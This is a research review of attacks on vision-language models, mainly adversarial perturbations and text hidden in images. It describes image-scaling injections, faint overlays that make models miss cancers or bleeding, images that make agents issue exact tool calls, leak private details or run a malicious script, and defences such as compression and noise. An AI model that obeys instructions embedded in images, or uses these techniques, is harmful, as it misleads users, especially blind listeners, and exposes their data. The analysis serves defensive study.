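The success rate depends on the similarity score at which researchers draw the line. If *s*ᵢ is the score for pair *i* and *τ* is the threshold, the rate for *N* pairs is

*S*(*τ*) = (number of pairs with *s*ᵢ > *τ*) / *N*

A higher threshold can only lower the attack's success rate. Both teams use 0.5, but Yuan and colleagues also report results for the same pictures and descriptions at three other thresholds, covering six closed models and the thinking modes of three of them. Depending on the model, FRA-Attack succeeded in 72 to 94 percent of cases at a threshold of 0.3, 45 to 77 percent at 0.5, 27 to 60 percent at 0.7, and 3 to 15 percent at 0.9. The average over all nine fell from 84 percent at the lowest threshold to 7 percent at the highest.

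Both teams gave GPT-4o the same written scale, so the scores can be put roughly into words. The next table illustrates the scale with invented descriptions. In this example, the altered photograph shows a torn grey sofa and the target shows a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall. The percentages are the differences between Yuan's rates at neighbouring thresholds.

| Score | A listener might hear | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
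|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | "A red bicycle leans against a brick wall." | 4% | 12% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | "A bicycle parked beside a building." | 23% | 46% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | "A close-up of a bicycle wheel." | 18% | 18% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | "A motorcycle on a city street." | 31% | 17% |
| Below 0.3 | "A torn grey sofa", or something unlike either picture | 25% | 6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 most often gave a description with the attacker's subject and roughly the attacker's meaning. GPT-5.4 more often gave one only loosely related to the target. Both kinds of description mislead a person who wanted to know about a sofa, but a loosely related one gives the attacker little control over what she believes.

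Jia and colleagues don't report how often IAU-FOA passed similarity thresholds higher than 0.5, but its average similarity was 0.54 across the five newest models and 0.59 for Claude Opus 5. FRA-Attack averaged 0.61 on Claude Opus 4.6 and passed 0.9 in 12 percent of cases. Near-identical descriptions were therefore probably uncommon in the IAU-FOA tests too, although the averages alone can't confirm this.

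Because an AI model does the scoring, Yuan's team checked the pattern without one. They took up to three important nouns from the description of each target and looked for them in the description of the altered picture. For GPT-5.4, at least one of the nouns appeared in 73 percent of descriptions, most of the nouns in 52 percent, and all of them in 20 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92, 76 and 28 percent. On this measure too, the alterations often controlled the general subject of a description but much less often controlled every main element.

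The appropriate threshold depends on the harm. If somebody wants to conceal a warning sign, any description that omits the sign will do. Even the success rate at 0.3 may then be too low, because it counts only descriptions that moved towards the target and treats those that are wrong in other ways as failures. The rate could also be too high, because the judge is told not to penalise extra information that contradicts nothing. A description that mentioned both the sofa and the bicycle could count as a success, even though the listener would have heard the correct information as well as the false.

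The marketplace seller, who wants his torn sofa described as new, shows a different weakness in the measure. "A grey sofa in a living room" and "a new grey sofa in a living room" have the same subject, so they would score above 0.5 on the scale even if nobody had altered a pixel. They differ only in the false detail, which the judge is instructed to overlook. Jia's and Yuan's experiments show that an attacker can often replace what a picture appears to contain, but they don't measure how often an attacker can change one fact about it and leave the rest intact.

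Prices, telephone numbers and web addresses are even harder to force. A description can score above 0.9 if its meaning is close to the target's, even if the characters differ, but a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless to a fraudster. An attacker who has the model's parameters can force an exact string, as the password sentence shows. Transferred perturbations have mostly failed to force exact wording or commands on closed models, so an attacker who needs a particular sentence has good reason to add it to the picture as text.

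## How can text inside a picture act as a command?

The simplest crafted image is a photograph with a sentence written on it. The attack works if the model reads the sentence and treats it as a request instead of as part of the scene. Developers deliberately gave models the ability to read text and follow requests, because people want to hear what a menu or a letter says and want software to do what they ask. An attacker who uses text therefore doesn't need a flaw in the vision encoder or access to the model's parameters.

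### From reading to obeying

When a model processes a word in a picture, it produces vectors similar to those for related typed words, as Ren and colleagues found in LLaVA. The language model then processes the meaning of the words with only weak cues about who wrote them.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, added text to a photograph of a tiger and tested separately whether models could read the text and whether they would follow it. Every model could report what the text said, but those with up to 32 billion parameters didn't follow it, even when it asked only for a greeting in place of a description. A 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all gave the greeting. Only the two GPT models also followed a harder instruction, to describe a cat instead of the tiger. Zhu attributes the difference to larger models being better at following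 instructions in general. A test on one photograph is weak evidence, but it does show that a model can read an instruction without following it.

People found the problem almost as soon as OpenAI let users upload pictures to GPT-4. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected three demonstrations that October. In one, a user asked for a description of a picture and got a greeting instead, because the picture contained visible text with that instruction. In another, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, uploaded a cartoon robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. The model put a summary of the private conversation so far into a web address on his server, and the chat window sent the summary there when it tried to load a picture from that address. The third, by Riley Goodside, used a picture that looked like a blank white square but contained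 off-white text. When asked what the square said, the model replied that it didn't know and advertised a sale at a cosmetics shop.

Willison's explanation was that language models are "gullible" and have to stay that way, because they are useful only if they act on the text people give them. This includes text in pictures. Someone who photographs a worksheet and asks for help with question three wants the model to act on the printed question. Developers can't train a model to ignore every request in a picture, because whether it should act on one depends on what the user asked for.

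It is clearer what an image-description feature should do with text in a picture. If a photograph contains a notice asking people to ring a number, the feature should tell the listener that there is a notice and what it says. The attack succeeds when the model leaves out the notice and gives the number as its own advice. A sighted user could look for the source of that advice, but a blind listener hears the same voice whether the model is reporting a notice or giving advice. Chrome extracts text with OCR by default, so a sentence in the picture can't change what the software does. The screen reader will still speak a false sentence if the OCR software finds one.

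### Text that people overlook

Suppose a plain wall in a photograph has brightness *b*, and somebody writes on it in letters that are brighter by *d*. The vision encoder begins by multiplying each pixel value *x*ᵢ in a square by a trained weight *w*ᵢ and adding up the results:

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = *b* Σ *w*ᵢ + *d* Σ₍letter₎ *w*ᵢ

The last sum covers only the pixels inside the letter. Making the letters fainter reduces *d* but leaves their pattern intact, and later layers of the encoder can amplify it. A person viewing the image on a screen can't see the letters on the wall below a certain contrast.

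Zhu tested how well faint text works on the large LLaVA model, using 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to pick the breed from four options and was right 91 percent of the time without an attack. Zhu then added text that named a wrong breed, in letters that differed from their background by at most 8/255. The model chose that breed in 37.6 percent of cases. The rate rose to 65.4 percent when the limit was 16/255 and 76.6 percent when it was 32/255. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Zhu reported the best of several font sizes for each setting.

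Perturbations limited to 8/255 and made on a smaller LLaVA model produced the chosen breed in only 4 to 8 percent of cases, even though the two models share a vision encoder. Zhu used fairly basic transfer methods, so stronger methods from 2026 might narrow the gap.

Text can also be too faint or too small to affect the model. In one of Nagaraja and colleagues' tests on GPT-4-turbo, letters only 5 steps brighter than their background never worked. At 10 steps they worked 15 percent of the time, and at 20 steps 19 percent. The team also tested conspicuous purple letters at five small sizes, with 800 attempts at each. Success fell from 38 percent at the largest size to zero at the smallest. Making text harder for people to see usually makes it less effective at controlling the model.

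A web page can make that trade-off easier for the attacker. If a page displays a 3,000-pixel photograph at a tenth of its width, letters 20 pixels high in the file appear two pixels high on the screen, but software that sends the original file to the model includes the letters at full size.

Attackers may also be able to distort text so that a model can read it but the OCR software that scans pictures for suspicious text misses it. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced in July that tilted or skewed text got past such scanners while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 could still interpret it. In its example of the technique, which it calls InkJect, a developer asked for a basic information page, and a hidden instruction made the model add a login system that gave the attacker full access to the site. The claim is plausible, since models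 learn from photographs in which signs appear at many angles. But the evidence is a press release that reports varying success rates between models without giving the figures. It also wrongly claims that little more than a single academic paper exists on attacks of this kind.

Outside laboratories, people who hide instructions for AI models have mainly put them in documents. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a motion, filed in a Connecticut lawsuit in July 2026, that used white three-point type to tell any AI model processing it to agree with the filing. The court sanctioned the plaintiff. The article also cites a study of 196,682 résumés, about 1 percent of which contained hidden instructions. Software often extracts a document's text directly, so the colour and size of the letters make no difference. These cases show that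 ordinary people will try this when they have something to gain, but they don't show how often it would work in a picture.

### Text that appears when software shrinks the picture

Shrinking a picture can destroy a perturbation, but it can also reveal an instruction that is hard to see at full size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this on the AI service Genspark and on several Google products, including the Gemini website and Google Assistant on an Android phone.

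The attack depends on how software combines pixels. If it shrinks a photograph from 3,072 to 768 pixels wide, it has to replace each block of 4 by 4 pixels with a single one. It calculates the new value *y* as a weighted sum of old ones:

*y* = Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where Σ *v*ᵢ = 1

A person looking at the full-size photograph sees roughly the plain average of the 16 values, because the pixels are too small to distinguish. Many shrinking methods use unequal weights. The crudest, nearest neighbour, keeps only one of the 16 pixels in each block. Raising that pixel by 160 steps raises the average by only 10, but it raises *y* by the full 160. A picture can therefore look like a dark, slightly grainy photograph at full size but contain sharp lettering after shrinking.

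Two smoother methods, bilinear and bicubic, combine several neighbouring pixels but still give some more weight than others. The attacker has to know which method a product uses and how its software library implements it, because implementations differ. Trail of Bits identified each product's method by sending it test patterns. An attacker targeting Chrome's image descriptions could skip much of that work, because the code that shrinks pictures on the user's computer is public. Trail of Bits didn't test Chrome or TalkBack, and it reports demonstrations instead of success rates.

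The user then sees a different picture from the one the model receives. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, displayed the full-size upload while the model received the shrunken version, so a careful user would have inspected the wrong picture. Gemini CLI, which runs in a command window, showed no picture. There, the hidden text made the model send entries from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The model could do this because the default settings for Zapier, a connected service, allowed every action without the user's confirmation.

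Trail of Bits recommends refusing oversized pictures instead of shrinking them, or showing users exactly what the model receives. A visual preview doesn't help blind users. An app could describe the shrunken picture to them in words, but the description would come from the model under attack. The company also warns that phones may be more vulnerable than other devices because they more often force pictures to a fixed size.

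### Changing one fact in a description

Written instructions can change a single fact in a description, which the perturbation experiments didn't test. To measure how often this works, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked models to describe pictures from 18 patients with visible, confirmed cancers. They used three pictures of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue. They injected an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy.

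The team made 594 attacks in the summer of 2024. They placed the instruction in the typed prompt, in the picture or in another picture sent just before it, and repeated each test three times. A physician judged whether each answer had missed the cancer. Refusals to give false information counted as safe.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
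| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so the team defined the attack success rate as the increase in the miss rate. For GPT-4o, the increase was 67 percentage points. The average increase ranged from 32 points for ultrasound and endoscopy images to 61 for images of stained tissue. The test used only three pictures of each type, so most of those differences could be due to chance.

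Hiding the text made the attack less effective on some models but not others. Clusmann and colleagues tried tiny letters and dark grey letters on a nearly black background, a difference of 17 brightness steps. Both worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 percent of cancers when the text was easy to see but only 14 percent when it was low-contrast, so the faint instruction apparently had no effect on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58 to 33 percent, still about twice its normal rate.

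The team also tried adding a reminder about medical ethics to the prompt, which cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65 to 28 percent but didn't help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the picture and the first answer for malicious content didn't help those three either.

All four models are now old, but similar attacks have worked on some later ones. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout a clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65 to 24 percent. The team also overlaid text on clips with visible bleeding, stating that there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the bleeding in every clip without the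 overlay and in 77 percent of trials with it. When the team made the overlay look like routine device information, Gemini's accuracy was 93 percent, but o4-mini-high did no better than with the conspicuous version. There were only ten bleeding clips, so the smaller differences mean little.

The bleeding overlay contained a false statement rather than a command, and the model accepted it as evidence. A filter that looks for commands would miss it, and so would a model that had learned never to obey text in a picture. The marketplace seller could similarly put a "brand new" label on his torn sofa. A sighted buyer could weigh the label against the tear, but a buyer listening to the model's description depends on it to mention both.

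The surgical team asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before reaching a verdict. The overlay made these intermediate answers less accurate too. The team concludes that injected text corrupts the models' perception, not just their final decision. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the same model writes the intermediate answers and may be making them agree with the overlay. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect the models. Accuracy on the bleeding clips rose from 42 to 67 percent for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50 to 37 percent for o4-mini-high.

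### Exact commands

To get an agent to pay a bill or delete a file, an attacker has to make the model write a tool call, not just a false description. A tool call is a structured command that the surrounding software carries out, and a single wrong character can make it fail. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested whether a picture alone could make a model write such a call while the user was asking for something else.

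The test used 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question about its contents. The model also had access to a tool and was told to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker could change only the picture. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right details, not if it merely offered to.

The text in their pictures supplies the output the attacker wants and gets the model to repeat it, rather than explaining a task. This leaves less for the model to interpret or refuse. A second AI model rewrites the text after each failed round, for up to 1,600 attempts per document. The table shows how often the different attacks produced the exact tool call.

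| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE and TransferEns: transferred perturbation, no limit on its size | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA: transferred perturbation, too small to see | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Written instruction in ordinary language | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| Written target output, one attempt | 6% | 4% | 32% |
| Written target output, up to 1,600 attempts | 47% | 47% | 85% |

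The written instructions in ordinary language were much less effective than those in the earlier studies. Here the instruction had to compete with an unrelated question, whereas in Nagaraja's tests the picture came with no request, and in the oncology study the false answer fitted the request to describe the image. Chen and colleagues suggest that current models may treat text in pictures more as information than as orders. If so, this tendency offers weak protection, because persistent rewording overcame it in about half the cases or more. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, made the unauthorised call in 96 percent of cases, so small size no longer protects a model as it seemed to in Zhu's tiger test.

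ARE and TransferEns failed completely even though the researchers let them change pixels without limit. Jia and colleagues' much smaller perturbations still falsified closed models' descriptions about two-thirds of the time. The two results are compatible. Hundreds of sentences count as a description of a bicycle, so a perturbation only has to push the model's output in that general direction. A tool call has one acceptable wording. If it is *L* tokens long and the perturbation gives each correct token a probability *q*, the whole call appears with probability

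*P* = *q*ᴸ

If each token has a 95 percent chance of being correct, a 40-token call has about a 13 percent chance of being entirely correct. At 80 percent per token, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,500. A perturbation loses some precision when it is used on a different model, and even a small loss at each token makes a long output likely to fail. Written text doesn't have this problem, because any model that can read can recognize the same letters and copy them.

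The comparison isn't entirely even. Jia's team asked only for a description, so their perturbations didn't have to overcome an unrelated question. The written attack in the bottom row had up to 1,600 chances to use feedback from the target model, and the perturbations had none. Still, a single attempt with written text beat ARE and TransferEns on all three models.

The rates in the bottom row come from legible text on the page, which a sighted person could notice. When Chen and colleagues blended the text almost completely into the page, success dropped from 47 percent to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85 to 77 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With letters 8 pixels high, the success rates on the three models were 5, 7 and 76 percent. An attacker targeting Gemini could therefore hide the text from people and still succeed almost as often. This is worrying for TalkBack, which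 also uses a Gemini model, although nobody has run this test on the smaller version it uses. The team's simple defences, such as compressing the picture, lowered the rates unevenly, and none brought them near zero on all three models.

The attacker doesn't always need to know the target model or the user's question. Text that the team developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 in 20 percent of cases and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39 percent. Text reused on the same model with a different document and question worked in 30 percent of cases for GPT-5.5 and 56 percent for Gemini.

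Getting a model to reveal private information was easier. In another 100 tests, the model's instructions contained invented personal details, such as health conditions, and told it not to disclose them. The attack extracted the chosen detail in 90 percent of tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99 percent on the other two models. In a chat assistant, the details would appear only on the user's screen unless the attacker had a way to collect them, like the web address in Rehberger's demonstration.

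The team also simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the chat platform Discord. The simulation included OpenClaw's built-in warnings against obeying strangers' messages. Typed messages alone never made GPT-5.5 issue the attacker's command, but they made Gemini 3.1 Pro do so in 32 percent of cases. Adding a crafted image raised the rates to 90 percent for GPT-5.5 and 100 percent for Gemini. Sending one of these images with a message to a real OpenClaw agent led it to download and run a malicious script.

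Newer models may be better at resisting hidden instructions. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) reports results from a general benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent, almost the same as for GPT-5.5. However, a limit of 15 attempts misses attacks that would succeed with more tries. In half of their successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, Chen and colleagues needed at least 17 rounds of 32 attempts, or more than 500 tries.

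## Can people who rely on descriptions notice a false one?

When an attack gets past the model, only the person listening to the description can still catch the error. A sighted person can compare the description with the image, but a blind person has to look for evidence elsewhere. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Being Accurate* that when blind people miss such errors, the fault lies with software that offers no accessible way to find them, not with the users' judgement.

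### Checking without looking

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who regularly use description apps and found that they checked descriptions in four ways. People tested an app in places they knew. One participant used it in a familiar bar, heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell, and concluded that it was making them up. People relied on touch and hearing. When an app described a package as possibly an ice pop, the person holding it could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Participants also asked sighted people, especially when a mistake could be serious. Finally, they tried a second app or device, but this didn't always settle the question. One participant photographed a room with two apps, couldn't tell from their answers whether an object was a clock or a hat, and wondered whether it was either.

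Touch and familiarity don't help people check a description of a stranger's photograph on a web page. For example, a buyer can't feel a sofa that is still in the seller's house. Context helps with some errors, and several participants had learned to correct common OCR mistakes, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", almost without thinking. But an attacker can choose a false description that fits the rest of the listing.

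A warning to verify important details doesn't give users a way to do so. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a study of audio and touch maps, notes that checking a spoken answer requires another person, another device or another trip. People therefore often skip it. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked 12 blind and low-vision people about the apps they used. In nine of the 20 pairings of a person with an app, the person never checked the results.

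People who notice an error may misjudge its cause. According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed small errors on their own camera angle or lighting. If a sticker in front of the camera caused the error, a user who blamed the lighting might just photograph the sticker again.

### How many errors do people catch?

Hong and Kacorri also directly measured how well people notice errors. Their 12 participants used a phone app at home to identify 15 grocery products, twice each. After each answer, they said whether they thought it was right and how sure they were. The app was right 76 percent of the time.

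Participants caught 49 percent of its errors on average. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether a label was correct. They felt certain or very certain in 84 percent of the trials where they accepted a wrong label, compared with 90 percent where they accepted a correct one. They also didn't improve with practice, catching 51 percent of errors in the first round and 46 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

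Participants had some advantages: they knew which 15 products they might be holding, could feel and shake them, and had been asked to judge every answer. They had most trouble with products that felt alike, such as ordinary and diet cola. People can't touch what is shown in a web picture, so they may well be worse at noticing a false description of one. However, the app's older kind of model gave only a product name, whereas a full sentence gives the listener more details that might seem out of place.

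Longer answers can also make an error more convincing. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, collected answers from human experts and six vision-language models to 600 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Blind and low-vision evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did. The models also rarely declined to answer. For 230 of the questions, the photograph didn't contain the answer, but Gemini answered 87 percent of them anyway.

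### Two weeks of everyday use

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, the researchers gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app modelled on Microsoft's Seeing AI to use for two weeks. GPT-4o described each photograph in one sentence, and participants could then ask questions. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction after each use. The researchers collected 551 entries and compared the model's output with the photographs.

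About 92 percent of the first descriptions contained no invented detail, and the average accuracy score was 2.9 out of 3. On average, participants rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction.

The answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, and the model gave false information in reply to 122 of them (22 percent). It declined, ignored or failed to respond to another 81. Of the answers it did give, 26 percent were partly or wholly false. Answers about text or graphics were even less reliable. The model gave false information in reply to 54 of 156 such questions, which is 35 percent of the questions and 46 percent of the answers given. The errors could be small but consequential, such as a wrong address or confusing 100 milligrams of a medicine with 200.

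Follow-up questions are also a natural way to check a doubtful description. When participants asked the model to verify something, its answers were fully correct 68 percent of the time. One participant asked the app whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it and got the answer no, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

Participants weren't asked which errors they had noticed, so the study gives no detection rate. The trust ratings suggest that many errors went unnoticed. There were 122 false answers, but only 26 of the 446 rated entries received one of the two lowest trust scores, typically because the user had acted on a wrong answer or asked a sighted person about it. However, a person could also notice a minor error and still give a middling score.

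Trust also grows with experience. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the answers kept being right. An earlier diary study by the same group, which used an older captioning model, found average trust of 2.43 on a four-point scale, and the new result converts to 3.07. More trust is a reasonable response to better descriptions, but it also makes people less likely to suspect an occasional false one.

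All 20 participants were experienced users, and they knew the researchers were recording their data. Each person contributed between 5 and 62 entries, and the study coincided with the holiday season, when some were travelling. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have made them more careful than usual. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates may not apply to current products. But *VIABench* (2026), a test based on videos from blind people, found that invented details remain a major obstacle, especially when a question doesn't match the scene. Closed models generally did much better than open ones.

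### Showing people where descriptions differ

Software can compare several descriptions for a listener who has little basis for judging one alone. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote three descriptions of every picture in a set of nine. For each picture, participants received one description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a combined description with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. They had four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

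Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with the list, and 2.62 with the summary. The summary figure is 4.9 times the single-description figure, but this ratio compares the number of claims flagged, not the share of false claims that people caught. The totals for all participants also include some mistakes.

| What participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
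|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims the picture couldn't confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims, flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

Participants flagged nine times as many false claims with the summary as with a single description, and a smaller share of their flags were mistaken. However, nine descriptions normally contain more false claims than one, so participants also had more to find. We can't say what proportion they caught without a count of the errors they missed.

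Disagreement between descriptions accounted for 112 of the 118 flags in the summary condition. People who heard only one description mostly looked for missing details or hesitant wording, which are weak clues. One participant judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no phrases such as "there may be", although that chart was among those that had produced the most errors. Disagreement can also mislead. Another participant doubted a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

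Average perceived reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with one description to 3.93 with the summary. Greater caution was appropriate because the researchers had chosen pictures and questions likely to cause trouble. The study doesn't show whether people would also lose confidence in accurate descriptions of clear pictures, or how well the method works when listeners haven't been told to look for errors. Of the 15 participants, 11 ranked the summary as their favourite format.

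### When models make the same mistake

Comparing descriptions from several models exposes an error only if the descriptions differ on that point. When they match, the listener may become more confident. A participant in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study said she felt "pretty secure" about the points that appeared in every model's description.

Models often share mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. The study covered language models rather than image descriptions, but it is a reason not to assume that models from two companies make independent errors.

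*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure called correlated wrong-answer agreement, or CWA:

CWA = (cases where both models give the same wrong answer) / (cases where at least one model is wrong)

A low value means that comparison will expose most errors. The following example, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how an attack can change that value. Models A and B each describe 1,000 pictures. The listener hears A's description of each picture, with a warning if B disagrees.

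Suppose two models, A and B, each describe the same 1,000 ordinary pictures. Each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, and when both are wrong, they give the same false description in one case out of five. Of the 100 pictures A gets wrong, B describes 90 correctly, gives a different false description of 8, and repeats A's error on 2.

Now suppose an attacker has altered all 1,000 pictures. Each model gives the attacker's description for 60 percent of them and describes the rest correctly. If the models fail independently, B repeats 60 percent of A's false descriptions. If they tend to fail on the same pictures because they rely on similar visual cues, B repeats more of them, say 90 percent.

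| Per 1,000 pictures (assumed numbers) | Ordinary pictures, independent errors | Crafted images, independent failures | Crafted images, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's description is false | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| B disagrees, so the listener gets a warning | 98 | 240 | 60 |
| B gives the same false description | 2 | 360 | 540 |
| Share of A's errors exposed | 98% | 40% | 10% |
| CWA | 1% | 43% | 82% |

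Comparison does badly in the middle column, even though the models fail independently, because an attacker pushes every model towards the same answer. Ordinary errors can vary, so two wrong models often contradict each other. A third model that failed independently would reduce the 360 unanimous false descriptions to 216, but one that shared the others' weaknesses would help much less.

On ordinary pictures, B would also be wrong about 90 that A had described correctly, so almost half of the 188 warnings would cast doubt on a true description.

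Real transfer attacks can fool two models with the same picture. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded so often against each of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that it must have fooled both on at least 56.8 percent of the image pairs. The two false descriptions may have differed in detail, so a listener might have noticed some of these attacks. But agreement between those two models would be poor evidence that a picture was genuine.

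Comparing repeated answers from one model is an even weaker check. Comparing answers from different companies' models offers more protection, particularly against an attacker who doesn't know which models the software uses. It offers little against a false "brand new" label on a torn sofa, since every model can read the label correctly and wrongly describe the sofa as new.

A sighted person is a better independent check, because they can still see the tear in the sofa when a perturbation misleads a vision encoder. Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers, and Aira connects them with trained staff. Alharbi and colleagues note that reaching a human assistant can take time or cost money, so people are likely to save this option for pictures that already worry them.

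### Listeners under attack

None of these user studies included crafted images, and no published experiment appears to have tested blind participants with them. The studies measure how people handle ordinary errors, which only suggests how they would handle deliberate ones.

Some attacks might be easier to notice than ordinary errors. If a perturbation makes a model describe a bicycle in a listing for a sofa, the description won't match the title and price. A shopper might still assume the seller had uploaded the wrong photograph, but she would have a reason to ask.

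An attacker who changes one fact leaves no such clue, so the 49 percent detection rate for groceries is not a safe estimate of how often people would notice a false description of a crafted image. To get a reliable estimate, researchers would have to give participants descriptions of both crafted and unaltered images without saying which were which, then count the false descriptions participants accepted and the true ones they rejected.

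## What can be done before the model reads the picture?

If listeners miss many false descriptions, the software has to stop more crafted images before the model describes them. A developer who can't change the model can still alter the picture, search it for suspicious text, or send the model a warning along with it. Chrome already shrinks large pictures and compresses all of them before sending them to Google, though for other reasons.

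Filters can only remove a kind of signal, such as fine detail or faint contrast. They cannot separate an attacker's changes from the original picture, so they can also remove legitimate content, such as the small print on a medicine label, which is often both fine and faint.

### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. To save space, it rounds the strength *c* of each pattern to a multiple of a step size *q*:

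*c*′ = *q* · round(*c* / *q*)

Compression removes any pattern weaker than half the rounding step, *q*/2. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, so faint, fine changes disappear first, along with the crisp edges of small letters. A perturbation survives if enough of it lies in the coarser patterns. Several research teams already keep fine detail out of their perturbations to make the attacks transfer better between models, and this should also help the perturbations survive compression.

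Moderate compression does little to stop these attacks. When Jia and colleagues compressed their altered pictures at quality 75 out of 100, the attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell only from 85.5 to 80.3 percent. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested another transfer attack, VISTA, which concentrates its changes in the parts of a picture that most affect a model's description. Against GPT-5, VISTA succeeded 94 percent of the time without compression and 92, 90 and 96 percent of the time at qualities of 70, 80 and 90. The test used 50 pictures, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

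A related filter reduces the number of colours. Jia's team rounded each pixel value to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 brightness steps apart. A perturbation of 4 steps changes the level a value rounds to only about 4 times in 17, but when it does, the rounded value moves by 17 steps. Across thousands of pixels of varying brightness, the average change is still about 4 steps. Rounding can remove a small perturbation from a plain wall, where all the pixels start with nearly the same value, but not from an ordinary, varied scene. The team's attack still succeeded 77.8 percent of the time with this filter.

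Shrinking a picture replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages. If an attacker has raised one pixel by 16 steps and lowered the next by 16, averaging cancels the changes, but it preserves a 16-step rise across a wide patch. In one altered photograph that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy examined, most of the changes were close to the maximum in either direction and formed large patches that followed the outlines of a butterfly and a flower.

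VISTA succeeded in 90 to 96 percent of trials after resizing to 512 or 768 pixels. The team had prepared its pictures at 224 pixels, so this resizing apparently enlarged them without discarding any detail. The result is therefore weak evidence of how VISTA would perform after the shrinking that Chrome does. Shrinking also has a drawback for the listener, because letters 12 pixels high become 6 pixels high when the software halves the picture's width and height.

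### Noise, smoothing and purification

Adding random noise leaves the perturbation *δ* in the picture, so the vision encoder receives it along with the original *x* and the noise *n*. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the noise has to be strong to mask the perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy added enough noise to cut VISTA's success to 68 percent on both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Noise that strong can also hide real details with low contrast, such as grey print on a silver blister pack.

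Adding noise to an image is less effective against written text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested forbidden requests written in images in letters 20 pixels high. Noise lowered their success rate from 6.0 to 5.1 percent on GPT-4o and from 43.4 to 41.8 percent on Qwen3-VL.

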